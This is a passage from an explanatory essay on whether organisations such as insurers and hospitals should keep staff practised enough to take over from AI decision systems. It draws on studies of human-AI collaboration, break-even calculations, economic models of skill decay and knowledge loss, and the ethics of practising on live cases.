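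Insurance can make a firm's promise to pay for mistakes a weaker sign of its staff's skill. Suppose two firms each promise €10,000 per mistake from their own funds. The skilled firm expects to pay €1,000 a year and the unskilled firm €5,000, so the promise costs the unskilled firm €4,000 more. Both then buy insurance for 90% of any payment and raise the promise to €100,000, so each still pays €10,000 per mistake itself. If the insurer charges them the same premium without looking at their staff, the promise still costs the unskilled firm only €4,000 more. Although the promise is ten times as large, it doesn't help clients tell the two firms apart any better than before.

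The difference grows if the insurer inspects the firms and charges the unskilled one more. Bauer suggests an auditor could look at training logs, drills in handling exceptional cases and staffing rosters. But in the model, an insurer that is free to choose does not inspect, because audits cost money and would end the extra premium it collects from skilled firms when it charges the whole profession one rate. Bauer therefore recommends a disclosure or documentation standard, so that firms could pay for a thorough audit and know what they were getting. If clients could see the audit results, however, they would need the firm's promise less.

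The proposal is purely theoretical. Bauer did not estimate any of the model's values from data, and notes that no study has measured how the share of errors people catch depends on how much they practise. Bauer works at Aegis Compliance and Strategies, and compliance firms could benefit from a market in such audits.

The documents on Bauer's list would also be weak evidence of skill. A training log records that an adjuster attended a course, but Gan and Gan warn that attendance does not establish that she learned anything. A roster lists the insurer's 21 reviewers but not how many claims they could decide, which is only 672 of the day's 10,000. An auditor would learn more by comparing staff's scores on replayed cases with a baseline, and by counting the claims they completed on a day when the software was off.

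## What it costs to keep people deciding, and how much to keep

An insurer may reasonably do nothing even if it finds that its adjusters could no longer take over from the software. Keeping them in practice takes working time. If the software decides claims better than they do, practising on live claims also means that some policyholders will get wrong decisions where the software would have been right.

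### When a person's final say lowers accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The table gives the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

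| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI did better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI was better than they were at a task, giving them the final say usually made the results worse than using the AI alone. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people using the AI. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds in photographs, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. Showing people the AI's reasons or confidence made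 no significant difference.

The results behind these averages vary widely. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments used simple systems from before today's large language models.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions raised accuracy when the AI was confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain.

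The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so automation bias does not explain this result. They also treated each prediction as independent evidence, although the AI had made it from the same X-ray they were reading. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

Studies of doctors using large language models mostly find that they do not clearly outperform the model alone. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 physicians on rare diseases. Physicians working alone succeeded at every stage of care in 0.8% of cases, physicians with AI in 10.0%, and the AI alone in 21.3%.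 *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

People still contribute when they have information the system lacks. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate. An adjuster who phones the policyholder may similarly learn that the ruined floor was a year old. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who kept their own diagnosis against the AI's advice were right more often than wrong.

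That resistance can be fragile. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones nearly five to one. But when they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if the AI gave no supporting citation and only 35% if it gave one. Physicians can also lose an advantage in information, since a hospital could give the AI the clinical history too.

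### A break-even example

The figures in this example are invented. A system decides 100,000 cases a year and gets 5% wrong. To keep staff in practice, the organisation has people decide 10% of the cases, and they get 10% of those wrong. They make 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases where the system would have made 500, so practice causes about 500 extra errors a year.

About 820 cases arrive during a three-day outage. Suppose staff who have practised get 10% of them wrong and staff who have not get 16% wrong. Practice then prevents about 49 errors, a tenth as many as it caused.

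The number of outage days a year at which the two sides balance is

d = 365 × q(h − s) ÷ [q(h − s) + (u − h)]

Here q is the share of cases people decide, h their error rate with practice, u their error rate without it, and s the system's error rate. In the example, d is 365 × 0.005 ÷ 0.065, or about 28 days. This assumes that staff could handle every case during the outage and that practising on 10% of cases is enough to keep up their skill. The second assumption may be optimistic, because the Polish endoscopists worked unaided on 47% of their examinations and still seem to have got worse.

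The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Outage days a year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| The system gets 1% of cases wrong, not 5% | 48 |
| Staff can handle only 10% of cases in an outage | 166 |
| Practice exposes faults, preventing 300 errors a year in other cases | 12 |
| An error in an outage does ten times as much harm | 3 |

Having people decide cases for practice lowers decision quality more as the system improves, because their decisions replace the system's better ones. The number of staff matters even more, because if the organisation employs only enough people to decide 10% of the cases, practice improves only 10% of the decisions in an outage.

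Two of the changes favour practice. People who work cases independently may notice a mistake that the system is repeating elsewhere, such as an out-of-date price for oak flooring. Errors during an outage may also do more harm than everyday ones if staff spend the outage on urgent cases, such as families with nowhere to sleep. But the organisation has to weigh harm on both sides, because errors made while practising on equally urgent cases would be just as serious.

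Permanent withdrawal of the system affects the calculation more than a short outage does. If staff without practice started at 16% errors and improved steadily to 10% over a year, they would make 3,000 more errors in that year than practised staff. Practice that adds 500 errors a year would then be worthwhile if the organisation expected to lose the system at least once every six years. If retraining took three months, unpractised staff would make only 750 more errors, and practice would be worthwhile only if the organisation expected to lose the system at least once every 18 months.

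Removing an automated system may not be enough to bring some skills back. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) presents a mathematical model that assumes a capability is harder to rebuild when little of it is left, because people need mentors and working routines to learn from. In the model, a capability that falls below a certain level keeps shrinking even after people stop using AI, unless someone invests in rebuilding it. The Finnish accountants did recover their skills, but with compulsory courses and outside consultants.

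The extra errors largely disappear if people decide the practice cases but the system's answer still takes effect. The practice still takes 2,500 hours a year (10,000 cases at 15 minutes each), or about 50 hours for each error prevented in a three-day outage. The organisation would also need to test whether the practice works as well when staff know their answers won't be used.

### Which staff a firm would keep in practice

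The example treats all staff alike. Singh and colleagues use a two-period model to ask which workers a profit-seeking firm would keep involved. A worker's *skill* is the share of a standard workload she completes correctly without AI. The AI's *capability* is the share it completes when it works, and its *reliability* is the chance that it works. The firm chooses *engagement*, meaning how much of the work goes through the worker. Engaging someone less skilled than the AI lowers output in the current period but can raise her skill for the next.

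For such a worker, skill changes from one period to the next by

(1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, h is engagement, α is the AI's capability and s is the worker's skill. The other two terms set how fast she learns (φ) and forgets (γ). Her skill stays level when h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ). With values from one of the paper's examples (φ = 0.5, γ = 0.3), that takes 57% engagement if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. This is Bainbridge's irony in numbers, since keeping people skilled beside a very reliable system would take almost as much of their involvement as having no system.

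If workers can't change employers, the firm wants their skill only as a fallback. It sets a target skill level and engages the least skilled workers most, because they are furthest below the AI and so learn more from each unit of engagement, and because their wages rise less as they improve. The firm lets workers above the target lose skill. The AI's capability doesn't affect this choice, because a worker's skill matters later only when the AI is off.

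When workers can change firms, they prefer the one where they will learn more. Singh and colleagues assume that every firm pays the same wage for the same skill, so firms compete for workers through engagement. This competition favours workers just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill is worth more to them, as wages rise ever more steeply with skill. Mobility can therefore reverse the pattern, so that firms engage their most skilled workers most. But if workers give little weight to what they would learn in a job, firms invest less than they would if workers could not move, because trained workers may leave.

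Engagement can also peak when the AI is moderately reliable. In the model, workers learn both from seeing the AI work and from taking over when it fails, so they learn little from an AI that always works or always fails. In the paper's example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time, a failure rate few insurers would tolerate. The peak weakens or disappears if workers learn only from seeing the AI work or only from taking over.

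The advice to build up the least skilled workers also depends on the model's assumption that each worker takes over only her own cases. A real insurer could send every urgent claim to its three best adjusters, and would then have a reason to keep those three in practice instead.

### The augmentation trap

Skill can matter even if the system never fails, because skilled people may get more out of it. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a worker whose long-run skill depends on how much she uses AI. If she uses it half the time, she ends up with half her potential skill. AI raises her output immediately, but her skill declines slowly.

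A manager who foresees all this may still choose heavy AI use, because the early gains outweigh a distant loss. The worker can then end up less productive than before AI arrived. If she is also worse off over her whole career than she would have been without AI, Caosun and Aral call this an augmentation trap. A worker who chose her own level of use, and valued skill only for the output it produced, would avoid the trap, but she can fall into it when someone else chooses. In their example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, she ends up with about 75% of her potential skill instead of 86%.

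In Caosun and Aral's model, workers take about 2.3 years to regain half the skill they lost, but this rate is an assumption. Caosun and Aral also assume that people never learn from using AI, although people in experiments have learned by asking an assistant for explanations. If the AI is good enough, full automation is optimal in the model even though the worker's skill falls to zero.

Better AI does not necessarily remove the danger, though. In a related model, Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds that a more capable system can make handing over work look worthwhile for longer, so more people end up with little skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that improving an AI's output without making it more reliable can reduce total output, because people put in less effort and are less prepared when the AI fails.

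All these models show how incentives could lead to a loss of skill, but not how common or large that loss is. Caosun and Aral suggest using people's unaided performance during AI outages as a test.

### Knowledge that people share

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider a loss that no single firm would notice. They distinguish general knowledge, which anyone can use, from knowledge of a particular case. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of investing, where a person needs to understand stocks and bonds in general and also her own tolerance for risk. People often learn both kinds of knowledge at once, and the general knowledge they gain adds to what everyone knows.

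An adjuster who prices a floor learns what that floor is worth and a little about local building costs. If she discusses it with colleagues, the next adjuster benefits. When software gives her the figure, she has less reason to investigate, so her colleagues learn less from her.

In the model, shared general knowledge grows with people's effort to learn and gradually goes out of date. Good AI advice about a particular case reduces that effort, while general knowledge makes it more worthwhile. Once general knowledge starts to decline, it can keep declining, because each generation inherits less, finds learning less rewarding and adds less. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. The advice then becomes useless too, under the model's assumption that knowledge of a case has no value without general knowledge.

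More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, and people do best when its accuracy is intermediate. The MIT Stone Center describes a policy based on this result that would impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let knowledge recover, then permanently cap the agents' accuracy.

That would be a drastic response to a theoretical result. The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, though Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that it helps design new proteins. When they let AI produce some general knowledge, the worst outcome is a low level of general knowledge rather than none. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model replaces each generation completely with the next, leaving out the older people who pass knowledge on, and argues that including them would change the results. But older people could only help if younger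 people had a reason to learn from them.

Capping the accuracy of medical advice would also harm patients immediately. Acemoglu and colleagues find that sharing human knowledge more effectively always helps, and that policy is much easier to defend. An insurer could start by having adjusters record why they priced a floor as they did.

### Other ways to get through a failure

Waiting is the simplest alternative to human fallback. In the invented example, if the organisation left the 820 cases for three days and then let the system clear them, it would make about 41 errors. Practised staff would make about 82, and unpractised staff about 130. Waiting is therefore the better choice when a delay does little harm, as with a claim for a stolen bicycle, but not when the claim is for emergency housing.

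Some organisations can also stop the activity itself, as the FAA did when it halted departures in November 2026. This works only if stopping is safe, and the organisation has to decide beforehand what happens to anything already under way.

A second system avoids both the wait and the need for practised staff. If it got 7% of cases wrong, it would make about 58 errors in the three-day outage, fewer than the practised people would. But it has to fail independently of the first system. If each system is down for three days a year and the failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for an average of about 36 minutes a year. If one of those three days comes from a fault at a cloud provider that both use, they will be down at once for about a day.

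Two systems can also make the same mistakes while both are running. Chen and colleagues built a diagnostic tool that combines the reasoning of several language models. For each model they tested, the tool named the right disease in 26–51% of the cases which that model had got wrong at the first visit. It was right in only 15% of the cases that at least ten models had got wrong. Different models can therefore correct many of each other's errors, but there are some cases that nearly all of them get wrong. An insurer that withdrew its software for mishandling a new kind of policy would have to check that the replacement did not have the same fault.

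A small reserve of experts would cover some of the urgent cases that a second system can't be trusted with. If the reserve decided 1% of cases in normal times, it would make about 50 extra errors a year instead of 500. Singh and colleagues give the example of Waymo, whose driverless cars call a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous. Such specialists regularly practise handling difficult situations without taking over ordinary journeys, but they don't practise driving the whole route.

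The experts kept in reserve also need successors. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's senior experts use AI well because they developed their judgement through work that newcomers can now skip. An insurer with three excellent adjusters near retirement would have a reserve for only a few more years. To replace them, it would have to let some beginners decide ordinary claims, and they would make more errors at first than the experts would.

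An insurer could combine delay, a second system and a few experts. It could let most claims wait, send urgent ones to the second system, and have experts decide the urgent ones that look unusual. If both systems failed, the experts would take the most urgent claims first. This arrangement would not be enough if an authority permanently banned that kind of software, but the insurer would then probably have more time to hire and train people.

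### Who pays for the reserve

A firm may be reluctant to pay for skills that its competitors can hire away. In one example from the model by Singh and colleagues, one of two identical firms ends up keeping its workers fully engaged. The other does not engage its workers at all and later benefits from the skills the first has built. The second firm earns more, 7.73 per worker compared with 7.47 in the model's units.

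*Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats society's ability to check AI's output as a public good, which individuals neglect because they receive only part of the benefit. In Battu's model, people likewise adopt more AI than is best for society when it replaces their own exploration and they undervalue the skills they will need later.

A regulator could require every firm to help pay for keeping people able to take over, so that none gained by leaving the cost to the others. Insurers, for example, might share a team of adjusters. But if they all used the same software supplier, a failure there would mean they all needed the team on the same day, and a team large enough for one firm would be far too small. Requiring a person to review every decision would also spread the cost, but much of the money would go on reviews that might not maintain people's skill.

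Within a firm, managers may leave before the loss of skill shows. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of managers' pay to how the skills of the people they supervised develop later. The firm would have to test those people without AI.

### Practising on real patients

Practice on live cases is hard to justify to the people affected when it causes more errors than it prevents, as in the original break-even example. Deciding whether to allow it is harder when it reduces errors overall but the people affected by the extra errors this year are not the ones who benefit in a later outage.

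Radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial found fewer cancers when they worked without AI. If radiologists read some scans without AI to keep up their skills, a woman whose cancer they missed could fairly ask why her screening was used as practice for other patients' screenings.

One answer is that hospitals already work this way. They let trainees treat patients whom a senior doctor might treat better, because otherwise there would eventually be no senior doctors. Today's patients benefit from skills that doctors developed by treating earlier patients, so it seems fair that they accept some of the same risk.

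But a supervisor can step in before a trainee does serious harm. The fair equivalent with AI is for the doctor to decide alone, then compare her answer with the system's before anyone acts on it. Where this is possible, the argument from medical training does not justify letting a worse decision stand. A hospital that wanted to let one stand would have to show that people practise properly only when their decision is final. Asiana's pilots were reluctant to fly by hand outside the simulator, which gives that view some support, but nobody has tested it for reading scans.

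If some live practice without this protection proved necessary, it should start with cases where a mistake is easy to correct, and patients should know about it. Letting them refuse would respect their choice, but those who understood that the system was more accurate would probably refuse first, leaving the risk to people who knew less. Assigning cases by lottery would spread the risk more fairly, though it would not amount to consent. The case for imposing that risk is weaker in insurance, because an insurer can correct an underpayment once it finds the mistake.

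### Skills that can be let go

Some skills are not worth the effort of preserving. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills, although some people had worried that pupils would lose arithmetic.

Calculators are also cheap and easy to replace, they rarely all fail on the same day, and people can catch many mistakes in using them with a rough estimate. AI may differ because it can take over the reasoning as well as the calculation. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether this makes the loss of skill worse.

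An organisation can more safely let a skill go if it has an independent replacement for that skill, or if staff could relearn it before anyone came to harm. It should also check whether other work depends on the skill. The Finnish accountants could have left the depreciation sums to software, but they still needed to know which steps the software performed so that they could ask for the same steps in its replacement.

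An insurance adjuster could similarly stop memorising the price of floorboards if she had a second price list. She has more reason to keep the ability to judge whether a wet floor will dry out or needs replacing, because she uses that skill both to notice when the software is wrong and to decide claims without it.
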